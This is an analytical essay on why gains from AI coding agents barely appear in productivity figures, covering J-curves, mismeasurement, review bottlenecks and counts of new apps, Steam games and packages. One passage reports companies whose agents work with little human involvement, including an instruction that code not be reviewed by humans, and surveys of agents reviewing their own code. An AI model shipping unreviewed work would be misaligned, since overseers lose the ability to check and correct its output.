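| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 100 |

Capital and labor don't change in the official figures, so g_A equals the growth in goods. It is −10% in the first year, zero in the second and almost +17% in the third. The correct figure doesn't change. Over the first two years, the company gave up 20 units of goods while the ten workers built an asset. The extra five units in the third year are a real gain in output, but they are the return on that asset. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises above zero, a bit like the letter J.

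Hidden assets are hard to value directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer their value from share prices. Suppose companies with an extra dollar of computer equipment are typically worth several dollars more to investors. The equipment alone can't explain this, so the researchers attribute the difference to the cost of installing it and to the training and new procedures that came with it. This seems sensible in normal times, but investors also pay for monopoly profits, and sometimes they are wrong. Anyone who applied the method naively during an AI bubble would take excessive share prices as evidence of hidden productivity. Ruthenis refused to accept economic indicators for much the same reason.

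In a later version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US figures for intangible assets related to research, software and computer hardware. The adjusted level of total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They described the effects of AI as "small but growing," though coding agents did not yet exist.

Those two percentages imply that the adjustment added about 0.3 points a year to growth between 2004 and 2017. Growth in output per hour fell by 1.5 points across Syverson's periods. The two measures aren't the same, but a rough comparison suggests that hidden investment explains at most a fifth of the slowdown. It probably explains less, because the adjustment must also have raised growth before 2004 for the gap to reach 11.3%. The J-curve is real and worth correcting for, but in the one large case where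 researchers have measured it, it leaves most of the slowdown unexplained.

### What the statistics miss

In the J-curve, official statistics miss something that companies are building for later. They can also miss benefits that people already enjoy, such as those from free goods. National output (GDP) counts what people pay, so a free map app adds little to it even if millions of people would pay hundreds of dollars a year to keep it. GDP can also miss improvements in quality. If a phone costs the same as last year's but works twice as well, the extra value isn't counted unless statisticians notice the improvement and treat it as a fall in price.

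Many people thought that these problems explained the slowdown after 2004, since it coincided with smartphones and social networks. Syverson tested this by calculating how much output would have to be missing. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion (15%) higher, or $8,400 per person. To account for that gap, new technology would have to have added $8,400 of unmeasured value per person since 2004. The total benefit people get beyond what they pay is the wrong measure, because GDP has never included that benefit and there was already plenty of it in 2004.

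Syverson compared this with four kinds of evidence:

- Productivity had slowed in at least two dozen other advanced economies, and the slowdown was no bigger in countries that made or used more digital technology.
- Most published estimates of the value people got from the internet were less than a tenth of the missing output. The largest, which put a generous value on the time people spent online, came to about a third of it.
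- If digital industries had really produced the missing output, their productivity would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years.
- If companies were paying workers to make free products, national income should have exceeded measured output. It did, by an average of 0.4% of GDP, but the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom. It also came from unusually high profits, while labor income had fallen.

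He didn't think any one of these settled the matter, but together they make it hard to believe that mismeasurement explains much of the slowdown. Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016) argues more simply that digital industries, at only about 7.7% of GDP in 2004, were too small to account for a gap twice that size.

Syverson's argument depends on the size of the gap he examined, which was in the trillions of dollars, so it doesn't rule out large measurement errors for AI-built software. If agents were already creating $50 billion a year of unmeasured software, that would be under 0.2% of US GDP, too little to affect his argument but still a very impressive amount of real-world output.

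Such an error is most likely in software that people write for their own use. When an American company writes a program for itself, the national accounts count it as investment but value it largely by what it cost to make. Suppose a scheduling program used to take 500 hours of work at $100 an hour, so it went into the accounts at $50,000. If someone now makes an equally good one with 20 hours of work at the same rate and $500 of AI use, it goes in at $2,500. Unless the price index captures the fall in cost, a better agent makes the company appear to have produced less software. If an accountant makes a small tool between other tasks, the software figures may not include it, and it won't appear in an app store either.

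But this software should still affect measured productivity. If the scheduling program lets a trucking company deliver the same goods with fewer hours of work, measured productivity in trucking goes up. Mismeasurement can therefore hide the value of tools that people make for fun or convenience, as well as the cost savings from making software, but it is less likely to hide the value of business software that helps a company produce more.

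### When "it takes time" becomes an excuse

The technology may also be disappointing. Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, listed "false hopes" first among explanations for slow growth in a time of technological optimism, and noted that some past technologies had disappointed. Byrne and colleagues cite the economist Robert Gordon's view that information technology is less important than the inventions of the second industrial revolution, such as electricity. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the explanation that computers were never "everywhere" in an economic sense because they made up a small share of the capital stock.

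The comparison with electricity also has a selection problem. People choose electricity as an example because it eventually worked. A technology that never delivered the expected gains wouldn't be chosen, so we can't use the famous cases to estimate how often waiting leads to gains.

A bigger problem is that flat productivity figures are likely whether large gains from AI are delayed or never come. Suppose you consider these two possibilities equally likely, and after three years the figures are flat. This had perhaps a 95% chance of happening if the gains are delayed and a 99% chance if they never come. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, so the probability that the gains are coming falls from 50% to about 49%. The lag explains why flat figures are weak evidence against large gains, but it isn't evidence for them. If optimists never say how long the lag should be, no amount of flat data can count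 against their view. But if their view gives flat figures after 25 years only a 20% chance, seeing them would cut the probability from 50% to about 17%.

The lag explanation also predicts which companies should gain, and some of those predictions can be tested in much less than 25 years.

If the J-curve explains why coding agents' gains haven't shown up in measured output, companies should be spending money and time to retrain staff, rewrite procedures, and replace systems that agents can't work with. If they buy the tools but do none of this, they aren't making the hidden investment that the J-curve assumes, and it gives no reason to expect a later surge in productivity.

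The lag explanation also predicts that companies that reorganize early should pull ahead. In the 1920s, productivity rose more in industries that had installed more motors on individual machines. A similar test today would compare companies that rebuilt their software work around agents in 2026 with similar companies that bought the same agents and changed nothing else. If the first group isn't delivering more working software per employee by 2028, that would count heavily against the lag explanation. Start-ups should show the effect soonest, since they have no old procedures to replace.

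This comparison has to include how each company was doing before it adopted new tools, because well-run companies may adopt them first and would have done better anyway. Early adopters would also pull ahead if they were only taking customers from rivals, as in Brynjolfsson's redistribution explanation. To rule that out, you'd have to check whether output per worker rose across the whole industry.

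An early slowdown, like the one in METR's 2025 trial, is as consistent with bad tools as with the bottom of a J-curve. Telling the two apart requires measuring whether the same people or companies speed up later.

The lag ought to be much shorter for software than it was for electric motors, because programmers don't need to put up buildings. But the summary of David's 1990 paper includes a reason the lag could be long. A steam-powered factory eventually wore out, and its owner then had to replace it. A company's data and procedures don't wear out physically, so it can keep using them for decades. Both points seem right, and they suggest that new companies will change quickly while banks and government departments take a very long time.

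The lag explanation also applies poorly to the kind of software Judge was looking for. A hobbyist who makes a game with an agent and puts it on Steam has to hear about the tool, learn to use it and finish the game, which might take months, but doesn't have to retrain a department or redesign a factory. So a lag of several years is plausible for productivity at a large insurer, but it doesn't explain a shortage of amateur apps well.

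### What national productivity can show about a model

Building a data center adds to GDP even if it turns out to be useless, so GDP growth alone doesn't show what the models inside can do. Productivity figures seem more relevant, but it is worth repeating Brynjolfsson's old calculation for coding agents before reading much into them.

Suppose that software developers earn 2% of national income, and that over three years AI makes every one of them twice as fast. If they write the same amount of software in half the time, the economy saves about 1% of its costs. If they write twice as much and all of it is as valuable as before, output rises by about 2%. So even a speed-up this large and universal would add only about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to growth.

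Doubling every programmer's speed would change national productivity growth by far too little to detect. Syverson compared ten years of quarterly data with almost eleven and found a 1.5-point fall in growth, with a p-value of 0.011, which implies a standard error of about 0.6 points. For three years of data against the previous ten, the standard error would be roughly 0.9 points, so growth would have to change by about 1.7 points a year to be statistically significant by the usual test. Most claims about what agents can do are compatible with a much smaller effect.

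National productivity figures can still test some bolder claims. If AI were already saving a fifth of all working hours across the economy, output per hour would be 25% higher. Spread over three years, that is growth of nearly 8% a year, which would be obvious in the national figures. Ordinary growth over those years would be strong evidence that AI had not saved anywhere near that much time.

National productivity growth, whether weak or strong, is almost no evidence for or against the claim that an agent can do a day's programming alone. A good year or two wouldn't show that the claim is true, since output per hour grew by 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973 without AI. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson similarly argue that optimism about a technology's future is consistent with disappointing recent statistics, and that forecasts and recent statistics should differ most in times of rapid change.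 Optimists can fairly dismiss weak national figures on these grounds, but only if they don't present strong ones as proof.

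## The case that human steps hold output back

Agents could be as good at programming as their makers claim and still produce few finished programs, because writing code is only one step in making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it. If people still do those things at their old pace, faster coding mostly adds to the code waiting for review, testing and release, because the slowest step limits how much software gets finished.

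An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release processes held up shipping, and that coding never did. In the 28 million runs it cites from CircleCI, an automated build and test service, activity was very high on the side branches where developers work on changes, but flat or falling on the main branch, which holds a project's official version. The article also describes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said that writing code and tests rarely slowed the team down any more, but that verification, code review and security now did.

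### Amdahl's law and the O-ring

The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the basic arithmetic in 1967, when the question was how much a computer gains from extra processors. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to produce a piece of software. Doubling the speed of coding makes the whole job 1.18 times as fast, and a tenfold gain makes it 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would be only 1.43 times as fast.

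Amdahl's law is about time, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer made a similar argument about quality. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin an otherwise excellent product. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, it works 35% of the time. Making one step perfect raises that to only 39%.

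### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain in coding reaches finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining the public record of their work with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot and when. For other tools they relied on traces of use, such as the first time a developer saved the configuration file that Claude Code reads.

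People often adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and was also busy on the day of the comparison. They took the matched developer's record from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 might have been using AI privately.

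The paired groups followed similar paths on every measure before adoption. The researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, a tool for packaging software. Both brought a burst of activity that soon faded. The long-run rise in commits (saved bundles of changes) was 109% for interactive agents, compared with 23% for Docker and 14% for GitHub Pro. The researchers treated the GitHub Pro result as no effect.

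The table shows the estimated rise 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with standard errors in brackets. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and a repository holds one project's code.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2% (17.6) | 741.3% (19.2) | 658.3% (74.7) | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 50.8% (4.5) | 187.0% (4.3) | 52.4% (3.7) | 3.9x |
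| Commits | 35.9% (2.9) | 109.1% (2.7) | 33.6% (2.1) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 11.0% (2.7) | 65.5% (2.3) | 71.8% (5.6) | 2.5x |
| Repositories worked on | 13.6% (1.7) | 25.5% (1.0) | 13.8% (0.4) | 1.5x |
| Releases | 10.2% (4.1) | 20.3% (2.6) | no estimate | 1.3x |

The last column comes from adding up the rises in the other three. For commits, the rises total about 180%, which brings them to 2.8 times the original number. If the errors in the separate estimates are independent, the 95% range for releases is about 1.2 to 1.4 times the original number.

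But the 1.3x doesn't include a measured effect of autonomous agents on releases. Demirer and colleagues set that effect to zero because the agents couldn't publish a release themselves, though a person can still publish one made up largely of an agent's work. The 20.3% may already include some of that work, since the interactive-agent estimates cover people who had also adopted autonomous agents.

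The results behind the 20.3% figure also differ widely between tools. Releases rose 29.2% (standard error 6.0) among Claude Code adopters, but only 0.2% (4.3) among Codex adopters, even though the Codex adopters were changing almost nine times as many lines of code as before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code was the better tool or attracted more sophisticated programmers.

### A model with six layers

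To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of layers, in the same order as the rows of the table. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with effort at that layer, such as reviewing, coordinating or making design decisions. If the output below rises by a factor A and the effort stays the same, the layer's own output rises by a factor of

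(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how heavily the layer depends on input from below. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another, and a value near zero means each is useless without the other. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort.

With those values, autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code should lead to rises of about 54% in files (the measured rise was 51%), 30% in commits (measured 36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in repositories (14%) and 9% in releases (10%).

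That is a good fit, though Demirer and colleagues had two adjustable numbers and only five results to match, all from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022. They describe the model as highly stylized, and they did not estimate an elasticity for agents because agents help at several layers at once. When they applied the autocomplete values to interactive agents, the predicted gains in files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too small. So 0.25 is a reasonable illustration of a bottleneck, but it isn't a measured limit on what agents can do.

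### Why releases reveal so little about coding ability

A single layer with equal weights shows what an elasticity of 0.25 implies. Let X be the amount of code that AI helps produce, H the human effort that goes into everything else, and Y the finished output:

Y = (0.5X^−3 + 0.5H^−3)^(−1/3)

The table shows how Y changes as code becomes more plentiful while H stays at 1. The last two columns use the same weights with higher elasticities.

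| Code (X) | Output if elasticity is 0.25 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2.00 | Unlimited |

The column for 0.5 matches Amdahl's law for a job that is half coding, so an elasticity of 0.25 sets an even tighter limit.

If 0.25 is right, it is hard to tell from the number of releases whether coding ability has grown modestly or enormously. Suppose a study finds that releases rose 26%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. That result is only about 1.6 times as probable if agents supply unlimited code as if they double it. Someone who had given the two possibilities even odds would now give unlimited code a probability of about 62%. No realistic study could distinguish ten times as much code from an unlimited amount, because the predicted increases in releases differ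 by 0.04 percentage points.

The limit is even tighter in the six-layer model. Applying its formula five times gives a rise in releases of about 9.5% from unlimited code, compared with 9.1% from the extra code that came with autocomplete. If the model is right, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing alone could bring. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so either they also helped with later steps or the fitted values are wrong for them.

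If human steps hold output back, a small rise in releases is weak evidence against the claim that agents are excellent programmers. But in that case, better programming alone won't produce much more new software.

### Other reasons the gains might shrink

The counts could shrink from one layer to the next without any bottleneck. A release can contain any number of changes, so a team that publishes monthly will still publish monthly if it adds three times as many features. Similarly, someone who does twice as much work on one project still works on only one repository. Demirer and colleagues saw similar but much smaller shrinkage with GitHub Pro and Docker, so part of the pattern probably comes from the units being counted.

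The estimate for releases also leaves out most of the developers. Demirer and colleagues compared each person's output with their own earlier average, so they had to exclude anyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption. Only about one in eight of the agent adopters remained. The estimate therefore misses people who published their first program thanks to Claude Code, and AI might make the most difference for them.

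Other problems make the gains look too large. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the 17.3x gain in lines of code. Averaging individual percentages also gives the least active developers as much weight as the most active. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

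Matching also can't fully correct for people who adopt an agent because they have just had a good idea for a project. If this bias inflated every estimate by Docker's 23%, the gain in commits would still be large but the gain in releases would disappear. But Docker's effects were much smaller than those of AI tools at every layer, so the bias in releases is probably smaller too.

Finally, the results are dated. The developers' records end in March 2026, so anyone observed 21 weeks after adoption must have adopted by early November 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits rose sharply after its release.

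### What happened inside companies

Public repositories also include hobby projects and leave out most commercial software. The October 2026 press reports that code review was absorbing AI's gains were about a different study, which looked at companies. That study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

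Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that the timing often depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests rose 23%. The number of finished tasks rose only slightly; the change wasn't statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%.

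This is stronger evidence for a bottleneck than a count of releases, because Chen and Stratton checked whether the tasks had become bigger. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

The paper's November revision uses data up to August 2026. The new sample has 720,542 developers at 655 firms, according to *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that in the revised results, lines of code rose 44%, pull requests 35.7% and finished tasks 13.7%, though the rise in finished tasks was of borderline significance. The wait between submitting a pull request and getting approval grew by 56.1%.

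The estimate for finished tasks is now slightly above what the August version had ruled out. Agents may have become more useful in the extra months, or the different set of firms may have changed the result. The gain in finished tasks was a bit more than a third of the gain in pull requests, and for interactive agents on public GitHub, the gain in releases was just under a third of the gain in pull requests. The two studies use very different data, so the similarity may be partly luck, but both show that much of the gain is lost late in the process.

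Companies were also moving people towards the bottleneck. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. The one-layer example doesn't allow for this shift. In that example, output is 1.26 times H once code is unlimited, so 43% more human effort would mean 43% more output. But reviewers are hard to add quickly, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code.

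### Is review a human limit or an AI limit?

If reviewers are there because nobody can trust the agents' code, the review bottleneck is partly a limit on the agents, though people who defend capability claims often treat it as a human obstacle unrelated to how good the agents are. The model of Demirer and colleagues allows for the agents' ability to affect the bottleneck by including a number for how much AI output each unit of human review can cover. If that number rises without limit at some layer, the layer no longer needs a human.

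Programmers reviewed one another's work long before AI, both to find mistakes and to spread knowledge of the code through a team, so some review might continue even if agents never made an error. The review queue could also grow just because there is more code to review.

But volume doesn't explain why comments per change rose 38.6%, as Woodruff reports. Lines of code and pull requests grew at similar rates, so the average pull request became only about 6% longer. Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision. The simplest explanation is that the submitted work got worse, though reviewers may be more suspicious of AI code than they should be. If the work did get worse, at least part of the bottleneck is evidence against the claim that agents can finish professional work unsupervised.

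The code in public projects seems to have got worse too. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared repositories that began accepting pull requests from agents with similar ones that didn't. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that some of these differences existed before adoption, so the true effects may be smaller.

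In their study, agents clearly increased speed only in projects where they were the first visible AI tool. Commits rose 36% in those projects, against 3% in projects that already used AI-enabled code editors. The second group had only 117 projects, and its 95% range for commits runs from about −14% to +23%, so it's too early to conclude that agents add nothing for people who already use AI.

Reviewers describe similar problems. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Developers blamed their heavier workload on the number and size of pull requests, on poor code, and on authors who didn't take responsibility for what they submitted. Some described shallow or skipped reviews.

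Skipped reviews should eventually let more bugs through. The day before reading the November revision, Woodruff had argued that most teams were approving AI code without checking it properly and shipping software that broke more often. Woodruff then conceded that neither claim held at the firms in the study, where review had become slower and more thorough and bug reports per developer hadn't changed significantly. Woodruff still cautioned that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be unusually disciplined, and that counting bug reports isn't the same as counting serious failures.

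Even if agents wrote perfect code, somebody who knows what the customer or the company wants would still have to check that a change addresses the right problem. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said they now spend more effort on this check, while 15% disagreed.

### What should happen when agents review and release

Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a gain raises output more the later in the process it comes. With their fitted values, doubling the lines of code raises releases by about 8%, while doubling pull requests raises them by about 25%. If agents took over all the later steps, human work would no longer limit output.

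Slow review could greatly limit software output. In Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's simulation, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current pace. It rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding.

If human steps are the bottleneck, teams that let capable agents review and release code should deliver much more working software than similar teams that use the same agents only to write it. If they don't, either the agents aren't good enough at reviewing and releasing code, or something else limits output, such as a shortage of ideas worth building.

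Few companies had let agents ship code without human review by early 2026. In March, Platform Engineering (2026) reported that no company in Jellyfish's data was doing so. In the November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

According to Newman and colleagues, other companies, including OpenAI and the security company StrongDM, have gone further and built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by the AI review company CodeRabbit. In the survey, 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote, and 45%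 named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

So far, using AI for review doesn't seem to have removed the bottleneck. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded reviewers may have been the most eager to try AI. Most developers who used AI for review were still reviewing the code themselves, so the survey doesn't test what happens when an agent replaces the reviewer.

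Faster approval wouldn't by itself show that the bottleneck has gone. As Woodruff points out, approval times fall when review becomes more efficient, but they also fall when a company stops checking properly, and it may take months to find out which has happened. A fair test would have to count finished tasks and follow the released software long enough to see how often it fails.

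## Has the software appeared, and does anyone use it?

Judge's test is easy to repeat because outsiders can count what appears on the app stores, Steam and GitHub. By late 2026 all these counts were well above their 2025 levels, and some had reached records. Downloads have hardly grown, so people now mostly argue about whether anyone wants the software rather than whether it exists.

### New apps doubled while downloads rose 2%

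The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives estimates for Apple's App Store from the analytics firm Sensor Tower:

| Period | New apps | Change on a year earlier | Downloads | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | 890,000 | | | |
| 2022 (low) | 420,000 | | | |
| 2025 | 600,000 | +30% | 35.4 billion | +3% |
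| First half of 2026 | 560,000 | about +100% | 17.6 billion | +2% |

About 560,000 new apps appeared in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Tilley reported 235,800 for the first quarter, which leaves about 324,000 for the second, so the pace was still increasing.

Sensor Tower can't see Apple's own data, and MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that the firm extrapolates from incomplete information. But according to Digital Today, a rival firm, Appfigures, estimated that launches on Apple's store rose 80% in the first quarter, close to Sensor Tower's 84%.

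The usual explanation is vibecoding, describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code. The Times report describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer who had never made a mobile app. He spent about seven weeks on a news reader that has had 1,300 downloads and made about $500. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and has had 20,000 downloads and made about $3,000.

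The 2016 peak shows that the number of new apps can surge without AI. People released 890,000 apps that year because they thought apps were a good way to make money, and some of today's developers may think the same. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if a decade of decline and stagnation had ended for some other reason just as coding agents arrived.

Total downloads can rule out a wave of big hits, but they are little help in detecting small ones, so the contrast between twice as many new apps and 2% more downloads is weaker evidence against the new apps than it seems. A 2% rise is about 350 million extra downloads in six months. Developers released about 280,000 more new apps than in the same months of 2025, so the rise comes to roughly 1,200 downloads for each extra app. Pérez's news reader had about that many, and the Times called it modestly successful. Total downloads would still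 have risen by only about 2% if every extra app had been a modest success.

### Steam's record autumn

The pace of new releases on Steam took longer to change. Indie-Games.eu's *Steam Released Nearly 9,000 New Games in Just Five Months of 2026* gives a total of 21,489 games for 2025, from the tracking site SteamDB. That was modestly more than the nearly 19,000 released in 2024. Growth was still unremarkable in the first half of 2026. Inven Global's *New Steam Releases Hit Record High of 720 in One Week* reports about 12,000 releases in that period, 19% more than a year earlier.

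The number of new games on Steam then rose sharply. Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) reports 2,887 new games in September, 3,765 in October and 5,253 in November. November had more releases than all of 2016, and almost three times the monthly average for 2025. October and November together had about 9,000 releases, which is close to the 10,000 Tetris clones that Judge couldn't find, though presumably few of these games are Tetris clones.

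Steam has asked developers to disclose their use of generative AI since early 2024, and 53% of November's games carry a disclosure. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz calculated that games with a disclosure account for 60% to 90% of the growth in monthly releases, depending on the period. By mid-2026, monthly releases with a disclosure had risen from about 13 to about 530, while those without one had risen from about 1,030 to 1,320.

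These disclosures are a poor guide to how much code agents write. They rely on developers' own reports. 松本 (2026), in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, notes that art is the most common use, and a programmer who wrote every line by hand still has to disclose an AI-generated picture. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* notes that a game without a disclosure may still have been made with AI.

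About 2,460 of November's games had no AI disclosure, more than the 1,790 games of all kinds that came out in an average month of 2025. This hints that many developers don't disclose their AI use, though something besides AI may also be increasing the number of games released on Steam.

Most of the new games have almost no players. Kicevski (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosures More Than Quintupled Since 2024*, reports that 83% of November's releases never had more than ten people playing at once. That count was published on 3 December, when some of the games had been on sale for only a few days. Low player numbers on Steam are also not new. According to one headline collected by How To Market A Game, 80% of 2024's releases had almost no players.

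If those two measures are roughly comparable, about 320 games a month had at least a few players in 2024, and about 890 did in November 2026. The share of games that fail has gone up slightly, but the number with at least a few players may well have more than doubled.

### Packages and public code

Programmers publish reusable pieces of code, called packages, in online registries, usually one for each programming language. Malo and colleagues compared the growth of four registries before ChatGPT, between ChatGPT and the first coding agents, and after February 2025. On PyPI, the Python registry, new packages grew 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% in the ChatGPT period and 23% once agents arrived. On crates.io, the Rust registry, the rates in the same three periods were 39%, 19% and 123%.

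Registries contain a lot of spam and abandoned experiments, so Malo and colleagues also fitted trends to screened counts. For example, a Python package was counted only if it had a second release within 90 days. The table converts their estimates into factors, where 1.20 means that the number of new packages grew by 20% more each year than it would have on the previous trend.

| Registry | Language | Change in trend after ChatGPT | Change in trend after coding agents |
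|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Python | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| crates.io | Rust | 0.82 | 3.31 |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| Packagist | PHP | 0.94 | 1.73 |

Growth slowed on three of the four registries after ChatGPT and sped up on all four after agents arrived. This fits the view that chat assistants did little to increase the amount of finished code and that agents did much more. It also explains why Gallagher and Dimmendaal found no jump in Python packages after ChatGPT's release. They had picked the registry with the smallest change and a starting date more than two years too early.

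The timing suggests that AI steepened the trend but doesn't prove it. The trend still steepens if the break is placed a few months earlier or later, and the best-fitting date differs between registries. Malo and colleagues also list spam, changes in registry rules and a growing number of developers as possible causes.

Activity on GitHub, which showed no rise in Judge's data, has since risen too. New public repositories rose 67% in the twelve months before October 2026, compared with the previous twelve. Pushes, in which developers upload their latest changes, were up 80% in the first quarter of 2026, after typically growing 15% a year. The increase appeared in 99% of the 184 economies in the data. Demirer and colleagues found that new repositories and merged pull requests followed almost straight trend lines from 2019 to 2024, then rose above them in early 2025.

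Some of this growth comes from new people. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice the usual number for a quarter in 2023 and 2024, so a doubling of new projects doesn't mean each programmer finishes twice as many.

### Following new apps for three months

Total downloads mix new apps with old ones, so Demirer and colleagues tracked the new ones separately. They grouped apps by the month they first appeared and added up each group's use over its first three months. For Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions, they counted installs. Apple doesn't show installs, so they counted ratings for its apps instead. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come pre-installed. They also counted new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, but had no measure of their use.

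| Store | New apps per month | Total use in the first three months | Share with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 until early 2025, about 100,000 by April 2026 | About the same in 2025 as in 2024 | From 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | Down from over 120,000 in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then up to about 60,000 | About the same in 2025 as in 2024 | Up slightly (under 100 installs) |
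| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 in 2026 | Falling, as it was before agents | From 18% to 31% (under 10 installs) |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No data | No data |

Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that agents have led neither to new blockbusters nor to thousands of niche apps with a small but real following, since either should have raised total use. They also reject the possibility that people are switching to new apps that suit them better, which could make users happier without adding to total use. Their reason is that a growing share of the new apps reach practically nobody.

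The first conclusion rests mostly on data from 2025, before most of the surge. By Sensor Tower's estimate, new apps on Apple's store rose 30% that year and did not double until 2026. Google Play had hardly any surge, so flat use there is unsurprising. The sample ends in early 2026, so few of the apps from the big increase have three months of data.

The second conclusion doesn't follow from a falling share, because the number of apps that find users can still rise. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps rises if the total grows by more than 50%. Sensor Tower's count of new apps for the first quarter of 2026 was 84% above the year before, so if the 14% share held in that quarter, about 23% more apps got at least ten ratings than a year earlier. For Chrome extensions, the number with at least ten installs rises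 if the total grows by more than 19%. Ten ratings or installs is a very low bar, and friends and family could account for many of them, but these figures don't rule out that people are finding more apps that suit them.

### Why might so few people use the new software?

At least four explanations are possible, and they have very different implications for what agents can do. Bad apps would count against the claim that agents make things people value, but good apps that nobody has found would not.

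| Explanation | What data would support it |
|---|---|
| The apps are poor | People who install them give up sooner than users of new apps did in 2023 |
| Discovery is slow | Apps from early 2026 keep gaining users for a year or more and catch up with older ones |
| Demand is saturated | People who find the apps keep using them, but each app gets fewer installs, especially in crowded categories |
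| People are switching to better matches | Total use stays flat while it moves from big apps to small ones that people keep and rate more highly |

Apple and Google could distinguish between most of these explanations quite easily by showing a random selection of new apps near the top of search results and measuring how many people still use them a month later. If apps from 2026 kept as many of those users as similar apps did in 2023, poor quality wouldn't explain their small audiences.

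For now, saturation has the best support on phones. Total downloads hardly change with the number of new apps. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026), a report from Taiwan, gives Sensor Tower's latest figures, which show 37.6 billion downloads on the two main stores in the third quarter of 2026, up 0.1% on a year earlier. In a market like that, a new app mostly has to take its users from another one, so doubling the number of apps roughly halves the average audience per app, even if the apps are as good as before.

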